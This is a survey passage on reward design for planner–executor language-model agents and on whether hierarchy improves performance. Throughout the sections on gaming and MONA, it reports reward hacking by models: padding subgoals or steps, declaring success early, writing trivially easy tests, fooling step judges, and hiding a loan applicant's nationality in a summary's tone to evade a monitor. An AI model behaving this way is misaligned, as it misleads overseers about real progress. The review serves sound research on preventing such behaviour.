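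Some designs reward the planner for its process. *RLTR*, the method in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (2025), trains a planner on how completely it uses its tools, with no reward for a correct final answer. The paper reports planning gains of 8% to 12%. Rewarding the process helps with tasks whose answers are hard to check, but the planner might also learn to make unnecessary tool calls.

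### When trivial subgoals pay better

Suppose a planner earns 1 for completing the task and a bonus $b = 0.2$ for each completed subgoal. If it completes $\bar n$ subgoals on average and the task succeeds with probability $p$, its expected reward is $p + b\,\bar n$. It can choose between two kinds of plan:

| Plan | Subgoals completed | Task success | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three real subgoals | 2.4 | 60% | 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08 |
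| Eight trivial subgoals | 8 | 10% | 0.10 + 1.60 = 1.70 |

The trivial plan might consist of subgoals such as "go to the countertop" and "look at the countertop". Improving the executor wouldn't solve the problem, because the planner would earn only 1.60 even if the executor completed all three real subgoals and the task every time.

The two plans earn the same when the bonus $b$ is about 0.09, and the real plan earns more when $b$ is smaller. But if the planner can write 20 trivial subgoals with the same 10% success rate, $b$ has to fall below 0.03. The planner can exploit any fixed bonus unless something limits the number of subgoals.

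Language models may write too many subgoals even without a bonus. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) tested an untrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen planner on 20 grid puzzles. The planner wrote an average of 8 subgoals per puzzle, while the reference plans had about 3.6. Many were low-level instructions such as "Turn left to face the wall". About five per plan matched no reference subgoal, but the test compared words and may have missed sensible paraphrases. A bonus for each completed subgoal would reinforce this tendency from the start of training.

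### An obedient executor can still harm the task

An executor can satisfy the wording of a subgoal without making the progress the plan requires. If the subgoal is "find a cup", the executor might open the fridge, see a cup and stop. A judge could reasonably mark this subgoal complete, but the cup would still be in the fridge when the next subgoal, "clean the cup", begins.

If the executor's own claim of success triggers the reward, it can get the reward even sooner by declaring success early. An executor that learns by acting in the environment could discover that writing the completion flag on its first turn earns the full reward. Zhen and colleagues let STEP-HRL's executor write such a flag, but they train it on a fixed dataset, so it can't experiment with writing the flag earlier during training.

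The reward can also mislead an executor that completes every subgoal properly. Thomas Dietterich described this problem in his 2000 paper on MAXQ, a method for hierarchical reinforcement learning. He called a policy *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if no policy that follows the same hierarchy earns more reward on the whole task. In his example, a robot leaves a room by the nearest door, even when another door would put it closer to its final destination.

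Suppose a kitchen robot has to wash a cup and put it in a cabinet, and its executor earns more for finishing a subgoal sooner:

| Choice | Moves to the sink | Moves from there to the cabinet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near sink | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Far sink | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Choosing the near sink is recursively optimal, while choosing the far sink is hierarchically optimal. Dietterich accepted this loss because an agent can learn a subtask once and reuse it if the subtask's policy doesn't depend on what comes next.

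MAXQ allows a designer to correct the executor's choice with a pseudo-reward, an extra reward that depends on the state in which a subtask ends. The method excludes this reward from the values that the parent task uses, so it isn't counted there as real progress. HiPER's value at the subgoal boundary serves a similar purpose. GLIDER's completion reward doesn't, and because its executor doesn't receive the task description, it may lack the information to choose the better sink.

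### Why some bonuses cancel out

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. In early experiments they rewarded it for moving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away. The agent learned to ride in circles near its starting point, collecting the reward whenever it headed towards the goal. Yang and colleagues describe a similar failure in a boat-racing game, where the agent circled to collect the same items instead of finishing the race. If a household agent earned a bonus each time it picked up a cup and lost nothing by putting it down, it could keep picking up the same cup to collect more bonuses.

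Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives every state a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. Moving from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ earns the bonus

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Over a run of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,\Phi(s_t) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,\Phi(s_t) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

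The sum of the bonuses adds and subtracts each intermediate state's potential once, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. If the final state always has a potential of 0, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent's actions can't change that number, so the bonus shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any bonus without this form changes which policy is best in at least one task.

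In the planner example, let $\Phi$ be 0.2 times the number of subgoals completed so far, with no discount. Each completion still earns 0.2 immediately, but the agent loses all of those rewards when the run ends and the potential returns to 0. The plan with real subgoals now earns 0.60 and the trivial one 0.10.

A language model could supply the potential by rating progress after every turn. Its ratings don't have to be accurate. If it overrates the agent's progress after one turn, the bonus for that turn is too high, but the bonuses that follow are too low by the same amount. The bookkeeping does have to be exact:

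- The rating at the end of one turn must also serve as the rating at the start of the next. If the judge rates the same state twice and gives 0.5 and then 0.3, the agent keeps a profit of 0.2, and it may learn to write text that produces such gaps.
- The judge must rate the situation and not the quality of the latest turn, because nothing later cancels a bonus for a good turn.
- The final potential must be zero even when a run hits its turn limit.

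The cancellation also requires each executor's return to run to the end of the task. If the return stops at the end of the executor's segment, the term $\gamma^{d}\Phi(s')$ remains, where $d$ is the segment's length and $s'$ is its final state. This is useful if $\Phi$ measures progress on the whole task, because the executor then earns more for ending in a state that is better for the rest of the task. If $\Phi$ measures only whether the subgoal is complete, the remaining term is an ordinary completion reward and has the same weaknesses.

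However, this safe form of shaping may do very little. GRPO compares attempts that start from the same state, so without discounting, every attempt gets the same total bonus, and subtracting the group's average removes it. Methods that credit individual turns can benefit more. Shaping changes the return from turn $t$ by $-\Phi(s_t)$, much as a critic's value estimate is subtracted from the return. This can reduce noise, especially early in training, when a critic's estimates are still poor. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* proposes this kind of shaping for agents, but its main experiments, including one on ALFWorld, are still only planned.

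### Step rewards in flat models

The clearest measurements of this kind of gaming come from flat models that solve maths problems. In that work, a process reward model, a judge trained to rate individual reasoning steps, has roughly the same role as a completion judge.

*ScalePRM* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model with a reward based 60% on the judge's verdict on the whole solution and 40% on the share of steps the judge marked correct. The solutions grew longer during training. For one type of problem, the model wrote 19 steps early in training and 39 later, splitting simple algebra into separate statements.

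This happened even though the reward averaged over steps instead of summing them. If two of five steps are wrong, the step score is 60%. Adding 15 trivial correct steps raises it to 90%. A planner rewarded for its completion rate would have the same incentive to pad its plans.

Another version of the reward divided each step's credit by the number of steps. The model then put its entire solution into one step, which kept the full credit. A planner could similarly issue a single subgoal that restates the whole task.

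A third failure resembles an executor reporting on a task it wasn't assigned. When the reward came only from the judge's verdict and the answer format was unrestricted, the model followed its answer with an unrelated problem and a correct solution to it. The judge graded the added problem and gave full marks, while accuracy fell to nearly zero. Strict format rules, including a ban on text after the answer, prevented this.

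In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition maths, using only scores from process reward models as the reward. The scores rose above 0.9, but accuracy stayed below 4%. The researchers attribute 43% of the gain in reward to changes in style. The problems are very hard for such a small model, so the low accuracy shows that it failed to improve, not necessarily that it got worse.

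The judges also failed to detect specific kinds of errors. One usually still gave a solution a high score after Tiwari and colleagues paired it with a different question. A completion judge with the same flaw could accept good work on the wrong subgoal.

Agents that use tools can show the same pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent whose reward favoured behaviour that looked careful and well grounded. Its training score was about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling its maximum output length didn't help, which suggested that the reward was the cause.

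### Tests that an agent sets for itself

The closest measured case to trivial subgoals is a coding experiment in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-turn tasks. The model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. The reward for the code depended on how many of those tests it passed.

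Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy, for example by giving every test the same expected output. Its code passed these tests and the training reward was high, but the code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. This pattern appeared across ten training runs.

The tests resemble a planner's subgoals because they set the standard for later work by the same model, but the experiment had no planner that stayed in charge over many turns. Farquhar and colleagues also told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that training would have something to improve, and they think this affected what the model learned.

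There is less evidence from agents with a separate planner and executor. The main example is Wan and colleagues' small planner, which learned to leave problems unchanged to avoid formatting penalties. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that coding models trained on a flawed test system could write plans that passed their cheating methods on to coders without that training. However, this cheating didn't arise from subgoal rewards.

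The evidence for each exploit therefore differs in kind:

| Exploit | Closest evidence | Status for planner–executor agents |
|---|---|---|
| Writing too many subgoals | Longer solutions in *ScalePRM*, a flat model | Inferred |
| Setting subgoals that are too easy | Easy tests in the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, one model over two turns | Inferred from a close analogue |
| Satisfying only the judge | High scores without accuracy in the work of Tiwari and colleagues, a flat model | Inferred |
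| Declaring success early | No measured case | Inferred from the reward |
| Leaving a harmful end state | Dietterich's theory and example | Inferred for language models |
| Planning less to avoid penalties | The planner of Wan and colleagues | Observed |

### Removing or withdrawing the bonus

The simplest remedy is to reward only the outcome. In the planner example, real subgoals then earn 0.60 and trivial ones 0.10. HiPER and HiMAC show that this can work on ALFWorld, although HiPER also needed its penalty for keeping a subgoal.

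Rewarding only outcomes gives an agent sparser feedback than rewarding individual steps. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) compared the two approaches for a data-analysis agent. With step rewards, the agent solved 78.7% of tasks on one benchmark and 64.8% on another, beating the version trained only on outcomes. The outcome-only version's outputs became much less varied, and its reward stopped improving after about 200 training steps.

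Designers can also use a bonus early in training and then withdraw it, as the Kimi Team did. Suppose the bonus in the planner example falls steadily from 0.2 to 0 over 100 updates. Trivial subgoals still yield more reward for the first 55 updates, and by then the planner may have stopped proposing real ones.

By the end, the outcome reward favours real subgoals, but the planner can learn this only if it still tries them. If it writes trivial plans in all eight attempts of a GRPO group, and each succeeds 10% of the time, 43% of groups contain no success and provide no learning signal. In the other groups, GRPO only compares trivial plans with each other. Withdrawing the bonus earlier keeps the planner from settling into trivial plans but gives it less help. Without published tests of such schedules, it is hard to say how well they work.

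### Counting only the worst step

Another remedy replaces the sum of step rewards with their minimum. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built a method called PURE on this idea. If a solution has $n$ steps with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$, and step $w$ has the lowest, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t \le w\\[2pt] 0 & t > w\end{cases}$$

An extra step can lower the minimum reward but never raise it, so an agent can't improve its score by padding. The steps before the worst one share the blame because they led to it, while later steps get neither credit nor blame.

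Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model on summed rewards collapsed after 25 updates. The model had learned to write introductory thoughts, which earned high ratings, without solving the problem. Training on the minimum reward instead remained stable for more than 200 updates and raised average accuracy across five maths benchmarks from 39.5% to 49.3%. Training on verified final answers alone reached 48.3%.

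The minimum delayed gaming but didn't prevent it. By about update 270, the model had started giving empty or irrelevant responses such as "Thank you." The judge found no error in them and rated them highly. Tiwari and colleagues set the reward to the lowest step rating from a different judge, and their model similarly learned to write very little.

In the planner example, suppose the agent earns a bonus of 0.2 only if it completes every subgoal, and the task succeeds exactly when it completes all three real ones. Real subgoals then earn $0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72$ on average, and eight trivial ones earn $0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30$. The planner could still collect the whole bonus with one trivial subgoal, but the bonus can never exceed 0.2. The agent also gets no credit for completing two subgoals out of three, so it loses much of the frequent feedback that subgoal rewards are meant to provide.

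Results improved further when Cheng and colleagues supplied correct answers for about 800 of their 8,000 training problems. Average accuracy rose to 53.3%, and training stayed stable. On one benchmark, the method needed about 30% as many updates as outcome rewards alone to reach the same accuracy. Training on the same mixture with summed rewards still collapsed at update 25, so a few correct answers can't make up for a badly designed step reward.

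### Checking completion independently

An independent check makes it harder for an executor to earn reward by misleading a judge. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), a language model judges whether a coding agent has repeatedly tried to fix a bug and tested the result. The agent could mislead the judge by running the same test several times without fixing anything, so the system adds programs that detect repeated and empty commands. Each of these checks can only subtract a point or leave the score unchanged, so the agent can't earn extra reward by passing it repeatedly.

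*HIPIF* (2026) applies the same principle to written subgoals. Its rules penalise a subgoal that mentions an object absent from the environment. In successful runs, they also penalise a subgoal that ends with a failure message such as "Nothing happens", so that success on the whole task doesn't hide the mistake. Neither rule rewards a planner for adding subgoals, but an agent can still avoid penalties by attempting less, as Wan and colleagues' planner did. The rules also don't measure whether a valid subgoal is useful.

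Fixed checks also catch only what their designers expected. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step rewards while still checking some final answers. After 360 updates, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that ended in correct answers, and training collapsed within five more updates. The team tried giving such solutions no reward, but the model produced forms of repetition that their detector missed.

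For a household agent, an independent check would have to examine more than whether the subgoal was met. After "clean the cup", it might confirm that the right cup is clean, that the agent still holds it and that nothing needed later has been lost. Most of these conditions are easy to check in ALFWorld using its stored facts, but on a real website each may need its own program or a person to inspect the result.

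### Approval without credit for later rewards

Farquhar and colleagues propose a different remedy, *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s_t,a_t) = r^{I}(s_t,a_t) + r^{A}(s_t,a_t)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval. The overseer, which may be a person or a model, estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The optimisation is short-sighted, but the approval isn't, so the agent can still learn to plan ahead in ways that the overseer understands.

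Invented numbers for the coding experiment show the difference:

| Tests | Reward for tests | Later reward for code | Ordinary credit for tests | MONA credit for tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Very easy | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary learning favours the easy tests because they make the later reward easier to earn. MONA removes that incentive, but it favours thorough tests only if the approval reflects their value. In the experiment, both methods used the same rewards for each turn. MONA earned less training reward than ordinary learning but produced much better code.

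A second experiment tested whether an agent could hide information from a monitor. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

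Under ordinary learning, the model hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect the decision, and the model scored about as high as it could without that information.

MONA's protection disappeared when the approval depended on results. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the decision-maker finish the task and used its reward as the approval for the summary. The model again learned to hide the nationality, this time in a form that influenced the frozen copy. Freezing an executor therefore doesn't stop a planner from learning to exploit it. Gao and colleagues value a segment by letting a frozen policy finish the task, which would undo this protection for the same reason.

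Under MONA, a planner's reward would come from an overseer's approval of each subgoal before the executor attempts it, with no added reward for the subgoal's completion or the final result. The decision to split one subgoal into eight would then earn no extra credit. However, the planner would learn to propose only the kinds of subgoals that the overseer can recognise as good. If an unusual plan works very well for reasons the overseer doesn't understand, MONA won't reinforce it.

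MONA also doesn't prevent exploits within a single step. In the coding task, the model could still write a program that returned the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than the overseer can judge reliably. A planner's subgoal is short enough to read, but the executor may take many turns to complete it, and treating all those turns as one step would leave plenty of room to game the reward. Farquhar and colleagues recommend MONA for future agents whose strategies people may no longer be able to evaluate, not for current systems, where they consider better monitoring the first choice.

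## Whether the hierarchy itself improves performance

Most papers on two-level agents report higher scores than flat methods achieve. But these agents often also have a new prompt, a shorter history or subgoal labels from a stronger model, and any of these could explain the difference.

Researchers in robot control had the same problem earlier. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to get through a maze or push a block. Hierarchical methods such as HIRO could solve them, while flat agents made almost no progress.

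HIRO's planner chose a new destination for the robot every ten steps, so it made fewer decisions per episode than a flat agent. It also chose places instead of forces on individual joints. Nachum and colleagues asked whether these differences made it easier to learn from experience or led the robot to more useful experience.

To find out, they trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. It took 30% of its training data from HIRO's runs and the rest from its own, so it could learn from HIRO's discoveries without using subgoals. It did about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth, a simple maze. The best version used multi-step rewards, so the training target for an action included the next three rewards:

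$$y_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \gamma\,Q\big(s_{t+3},\pi(s_{t+3})\big)$$

A flat agent with multi-step rewards but without HIRO's runs still failed. HIRO's main advantage was therefore that it explored better.

Nachum and colleagues then gave flat agents two ways to explore more consistently. In one, the agent switched at random between a policy trained on the task and a policy trained to walk to random points, keeping each choice for several steps. In the other, it switched between five policies, all trained on the task. Each scheme matched the hierarchical methods on three of the four tasks.

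These agents had no planner, but their policy for walking to random points is much like HIRO's executor. Their performance fell when the policies shared one network, as did HIRO's. HiPER and HiMAC also put both levels into one set of weights. The study covered only fixed-length subgoals with destinations given as coordinates, and it didn't test whether hierarchy helps an agent transfer skills to new tasks.

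### Repeating the test with language models

Researchers could do a similar test with language-model agents by recording HiPER's runs, deleting the subgoals and training a flat agent on the remaining commands. The flat agent would need an off-policy method such as ArCHer's, because PPO and GRPO learn only from the current policy's runs. The main experiments on HiPER don't include such a test, and neither do those on *HIPIF*, a method that trains one model to write subgoals and compress the history of finished ones.

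GLIDER's offline experiments come closer to isolating the effect of hierarchy. Its flat and two-level versions both learned from recorded runs, so neither could improve its data by exploring. The two-level version scored higher at all three model sizes. If both versions used the same runs, exploration can't explain this gain. But the two-level version also had subtasks written by GPT-4, which may have helped it as much as the hierarchy did.

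Flat language-model agents already have the benefit that multi-step rewards gave the shadow agent. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all training methods for language models judge a decision by the run's full return, which includes every later reward.

At least five explanations are possible when a two-level agent scores higher:

| Possible cause | Test that would isolate it | Closest published result |
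|---|---|---|
| Better credit assignment | Same prompt, different advantages | HiPER beat GiGPO by 4.2 points with the same template, but also had a penalty for KEEP |
| Better exploration | Train a flat agent on the two-level agent's runs | The shadow agent matched HIRO on three of four robot tasks |
| A prompt that asks for plans | Same algorithm, with and without the prompt | HiPER's template raised PPO by 13 points |
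| Shorter context | Same subgoals, with full or compressed history | Discarding history raised Kimi K2.5's single agent by 14.3 points on BrowseComp |
| Subgoal labels from a stronger model | Same method, with labels from different sources | GPT-4o's segment boundaries beat a cut every three turns by 1 to 2.7 points |

### Prompts and labels

Asking a model for subgoals doesn't seem to help without training. *HIPIF* tests HiAgent, a prompting method that asks for subgoals and compresses the history of finished ones. On ALFWorld, switching from an ordinary prompt to HiAgent lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 48.0% to 42.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 60.3% to 47.3%. On ScienceWorld, the two models dropped by about 15 and 12 points, respectively. HiPER's template also made its untrained model perform worse.

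Peng and colleagues cite HiPER's large gains on multi-stage tasks as evidence for hierarchy. On ALFWorld's two-object tasks, their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 91.3% with HiPER and 76.4% with GiGPO. But it scored 92.9% when they trained it with GiGPO using HiPER's template, so the template alone can account for the gain on these tasks. HiPER still led by 8 to 20 points on the tasks that involve heating, cooling or examining an object under a lamp, although some of these results varied widely between seeds.

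There is less evidence on whether subgoal labels help. Gao and colleagues' comparison of segment boundaries tests where subgoals begin and end, but not their content. HiPER does very well on ALFWorld without subgoal labels, so they aren't necessary there. They may matter more on tasks where a small model can't propose sensible subgoals by itself.

### A flat method that beats most hierarchies

Comparisons within one paper are more informative when the methods share a starting model and training setup. *HIPIF* includes one with Qwen2.5-3B on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and VirtualHome, another simulation of household activities:

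| Method | Subgoals | ALFWorld (%) | VirtualHome (%) | ScienceWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No | 73.4 | 46.9 | 43.1 |
| GiGPO | No | 93.8 | 60.9 | 58.1 |
| HiAgent prompt with GRPO | Yes | 85.9 | 48.9 | 46.1 |
| HiPER | Yes | 88.3 | 45.5 | 42.6 |
| *HIPIF* | Yes | 96.1 | 63.3 | 64.8 |

GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state, improved on GRPO by 14 to 20 points without any subgoals. Adding subgoals and a compressed history to GRPO raised its score by 12.5 points on ALFWorld, but by only 2 and 3 points on the other two benchmarks. In these runs, better credit assignment helped more than the hierarchy did.

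HiPER scored below GiGPO on all three benchmarks, the opposite of what Peng and colleagues found on ALFWorld and WebShop. The researchers used GiGPO's settings for every reinforcement-learning method. Those settings may not suit HiPER, which is sensitive to its penalty for keeping a subgoal.

HIPIF beat GiGPO by 2.3 points on ALFWorld, 2.4 on VirtualHome and 6.7 on ScienceWorld, but the paper gives no measure of spread. HIPIF differs from GiGPO in more than its subgoals. Before each decision, the model writes a reflection on whether the current subgoal is complete, and the training penalises obvious errors such as repeating a command that changed nothing. Without those penalties, HIPIF scored 90.3%, 57.9% and 57.0%, below GiGPO on all three benchmarks. A flat agent could also be trained with a penalty for repeated commands, so the hierarchy may account for little of HIPIF's lead.

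### Shorter histories

HIPIF replaces the history of each finished subgoal with one short record, such as "put the first toiletpaper in toilet" and its result. The agent sees only these records and the full history of the current subgoal. In one published ALFWorld run, the task was to put two rolls of toilet paper in a toilet. After placing one roll, the agent went to look for another, while the version without subgoals lost track of its progress and tried to pick up the same roll again.

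On average, HIPIF read 16,600 tokens per ALFWorld run, and the version without subgoals read 37,800. HIPIF also finished in an average of 16.5 turns instead of 38.0, so both versions read about 1,000 tokens per turn. Tokens per turn were almost equal on VirtualHome and ScienceWorld as well. Most of the reduction therefore came from finishing in fewer turns. Compression may still have helped HIPIF finish sooner, since the history in the version without subgoals would have kept growing.

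The experiment can't separate these effects because it removed the subgoals and the compression together. Its results also probably contain a copying error, because on ALFWorld the 3-billion-parameter version without subgoals has exactly the same scores as PPO and RLOO (another flat method) in all six task categories.

STEP-HRL's version without progress summaries also doesn't show whether the hierarchy itself helps, because it gave the executor less memory instead of a longer history. The clearest evidence is Kimi K2.5's result on BrowseComp, where letting the single agent discard its history gave it most of the benefit of delegating.

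### Scores from different papers

The table below lists results from several papers. "Own runs" means the agent learned mainly from runs it generated itself. GiGPO and VETTA are flat in the sense that they set no subgoals.

| System and model | Main training data | Prompt | Seeds | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiPER, 7B | Own runs | Keep or switch, subgoal, command | 3 | 97.4 | 83.3 | GiGPO: 90.8, 75.2 |
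| HiMAC, 7B | Own runs | Whole plan first | 3 | 92.1 | 84.1 | GiGPO: 90.8, 75.2 |
| STAC, 0.6B | Own runs | As in HiPER | 3 | 91.4 | 69.3 | HiPER without its penalty: 83.3, 61.4 |
| *HIPIF*, 7B | Own runs | Reflection, subgoal, compressed history | – | 99.2 | – | Without subgoals: 87.5 |
| STEP-HRL, 8B | Annotated expert runs and own runs | Subtask and summary | – | 97.8 | – | GLIDER: 75.4 |
| Multi², 7B | Annotated expert runs and own runs | Subgoal, then command | – | 50.7 | – | GLIDER, retrained: 45.7 |
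| GiGPO, 7B | Own runs | Reasoning, then command | 3 | 90.8 | 75.2 | GRPO: 85.4, 66.1 |
| VETTA, 7B | Own runs | No subgoals | 1 | 95.5 | – | Turn-PPO: 94.3 |

These scores are not a sound basis for ranking the systems, because the same method can score very differently in different papers. With a 7-billion-parameter model, flat GRPO scored 77.6% on ALFWorld in the HiMAC paper and 85.4% in the tests by Peng and colleagues. That 7.8-point gap is larger than HiPER's 6.6-point lead over GiGPO, whose scores Peng and colleagues copied from the GiGPO paper. HiPER scored 95.3% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model in its own paper but only 88.3% with a 3-billion-parameter model in the HIPIF experiments.

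The training data and tests differ too. STEP-HRL learned from annotated expert runs, while HiPER learned from its own attempts. Multi²'s figure comes from a harder test, on which GLIDER also scored far lower than in other papers.

ALFWorld also has little room left for improvement. On the 134 tasks in new rooms, a 97.4% success rate means three or four failures, so even a perfect agent would lead by only 2.6 points. The standard error is about 1.5 points for a single run through the tasks. If two agents differed on only four tasks and the same agent won all four, chance would produce this result one time in eight. Harder tasks would help distinguish agents more than additional training seeds would.

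WebShop leaves more room for improvement, with the best scores around 84%. HiPER and HiMAC both beat GiGPO on it by 8 to 9 points with 7-billion-parameter models, which is better evidence that something in their designs helps. HiMAC's version with simultaneous updates scored slightly below GiGPO, so a written plan by itself probably isn't enough.

### Larger models and longer tasks

Hierarchy might matter less for larger models, which may organise their own work better. At 3 billion parameters, full HIPIF beat the version without subgoals by 22 points on ALFWorld, 16 on VirtualHome and 22 on ScienceWorld. At 7 billion, the gains were 12, 9 and 8 points. Limited room for improvement could explain the smaller gain on ALFWorld, but it is a less likely explanation on VirtualHome and ScienceWorld, where the larger model scored only 68.8% and 71.5%. GLIDER showed the opposite pattern, with the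 largest gain at 8 billion parameters, although its flat 8B baseline was unusually weak. HIPIF was tested at only two model sizes and GLIDER at three, which is too few to establish a trend.

For models above 8 billion parameters, the evidence comes mostly from the web-search systems M-GRPO and Kimi K2.5, and neither comparison isolates the effect of the hierarchy. M-GRPO used twice as many GPUs as its single-agent baseline, and K2.5's sub-agents gave it extra context as well as a division of labour.

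The tasks in most of these experiments are also fairly short. HIPIF needed 15 turns on ScienceWorld and about 30 on VirtualHome. Memory and credit assignment would be harder for a flat agent on a task with hundreds of turns, so hierarchy could help more there. But early planning mistakes could also do more harm over that many turns.

### Where web agents fail

How well the executor carries out a plan limits how much the planner can help. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* measures planning and execution separately on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding a shop's opening hours and setting that shop as the home store. The agents had no reinforcement learning on these tasks, so the results show what planners and executors do badly without it.

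The researchers compared plans by gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, with human plans based on expert annotations. The model's ordinary written plans matched 61% of the human steps directly, split another 30% into smaller steps, covered 6% only in part and left out 4%. The model's plans were too long, averaging 5.5 subgoals against 3.0 in the human plans, and 29% of the model's steps matched nothing in the human plans.

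The executor did worse than the planner. When given the human plans, it completed every subgoal in only 38.5% of them. Plans averaged three subgoals, so if subgoals are independent and equally hard, the executor failed roughly 27% of them. By comparison, the planner missed all or part of 10% of the human steps.

Better plans could also have improved results only a little. When the model wrote its plans in PDDL, a formal language that states the conditions and effects of each step, the agent did only slightly worse than with human plans. But even with human plans, the agent failed nearly two thirds of the tasks. More than a third of all actions changed nothing on the page, and when the agent tried to go directly to an address, the page didn't exist about a third of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than gpt-5-nano with the same human plans, succeeding on 29.2% and 17.3%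 of tasks. However, gpt-5-nano also judged every result, which may have favoured its own runs.

These figures don't separate planning failures from execution failures exactly, because a subgoal can be too large for its executor. When the model split a human step that the executor couldn't carry out, the smaller steps worked in 68% of cases. Some failures counted as execution failures therefore look like planning failures. Replanning once after the agent had explored the site also raised its success rate substantially, although the new plans resembled the human ones less. Agents that choose subgoals as they go, as HiPER does, may therefore have an advantage over agents that write the whole plan first.

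### Flat models that learn to plan

Flat training may also improve planning without a separate planner. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this in eight models, mostly on maths problems. They divided each solution into planning tokens, which belong to phrases such as "let's try a different approach", and execution tokens, which are all the others, including calculations.

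To find the planning phrases, they collected sequences of three to five words from correct solutions and grouped those with similar meanings. They kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions, since a phrase about strategy should recur across more problems than a particular calculation does. Removing 30% of the phrases at random left the main patterns unchanged.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the models first became more certain about execution tokens. Later, their planning phrases became more varied, while the steps that followed each phrase remained about as varied as before. Accuracy and solution length rose over the same period. Wang and colleagues conclude that models first make their procedures reliable and then improve by exploring new strategies. In some stronger models, the initial phase was short or absent.

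This order fits the web results, where better plans could help little because execution was unreliable. But the link between planning phrases and accuracy is a correlation. A model that writes longer solutions will probably use a wider range of such phrases, whether or not the phrases improve accuracy.

Changing the training gives stronger evidence. GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage, so the many execution tokens dominate the update. HICRA, which Wang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, strengthens the learning signal for planning tokens. They report that it significantly outperformed strong baselines. This supports their explanation only if strengthening the signal for other tokens by the same amount helps less. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* suggests that the distinction between planning and execution should matter even more for agents, whose strategic decisions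 differ more sharply from routine commands.

HICRA has no separate planner, and its subgoals exist only as phrases within a single solution. It is closer to VETTA, which shifts credit among the tokens of a turn, than to HiPER.

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, looked for subgoals inside a flat model. They trained small sequence models from scratch to predict the next action of agents that visited coloured locations in a set order. One model learned from a grid world and another from a simulated four-legged robot. The training data contained no rewards or subgoal labels.

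In the grid world, a simple linear classifier could read the agent's current subgoal from the model's internal activations. The researchers then trained a small controller for each subgoal $g$, which changes the activations $e$ halfway through the model:

$$e \leftarrow e + U^{(g)}e$$

Here $U^{(g)}$ is a learned matrix. Switching on the right controllers in the right order let the model, without retraining, complete longer sequences than it had seen in training, with the subgoals in new combinations.

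These controllers required subgoal labels, so Kobayashi and colleagues trained a second network to discover controllers without labels. It learned to keep one controller active for many steps and then switch, like an option with a termination condition. They then used reinforcement learning to choose among controllers instead of single actions. This solved tasks with sparse rewards where ordinary reinforcement learning on the same model failed.

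So the flat model had learned about subgoals from prediction alone, but ordinary reinforcement learning couldn't make good use of them. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that varying one action at a time rarely produces a long, purposeful sequence, whereas one change of controller can send the agent to a new location. None of the tasks involved language, and the researchers built them from reusable subgoals, which favours their method. Still, like the 2019 robot experiments, the result suggests that a hierarchy can help by making exploration more consistent.
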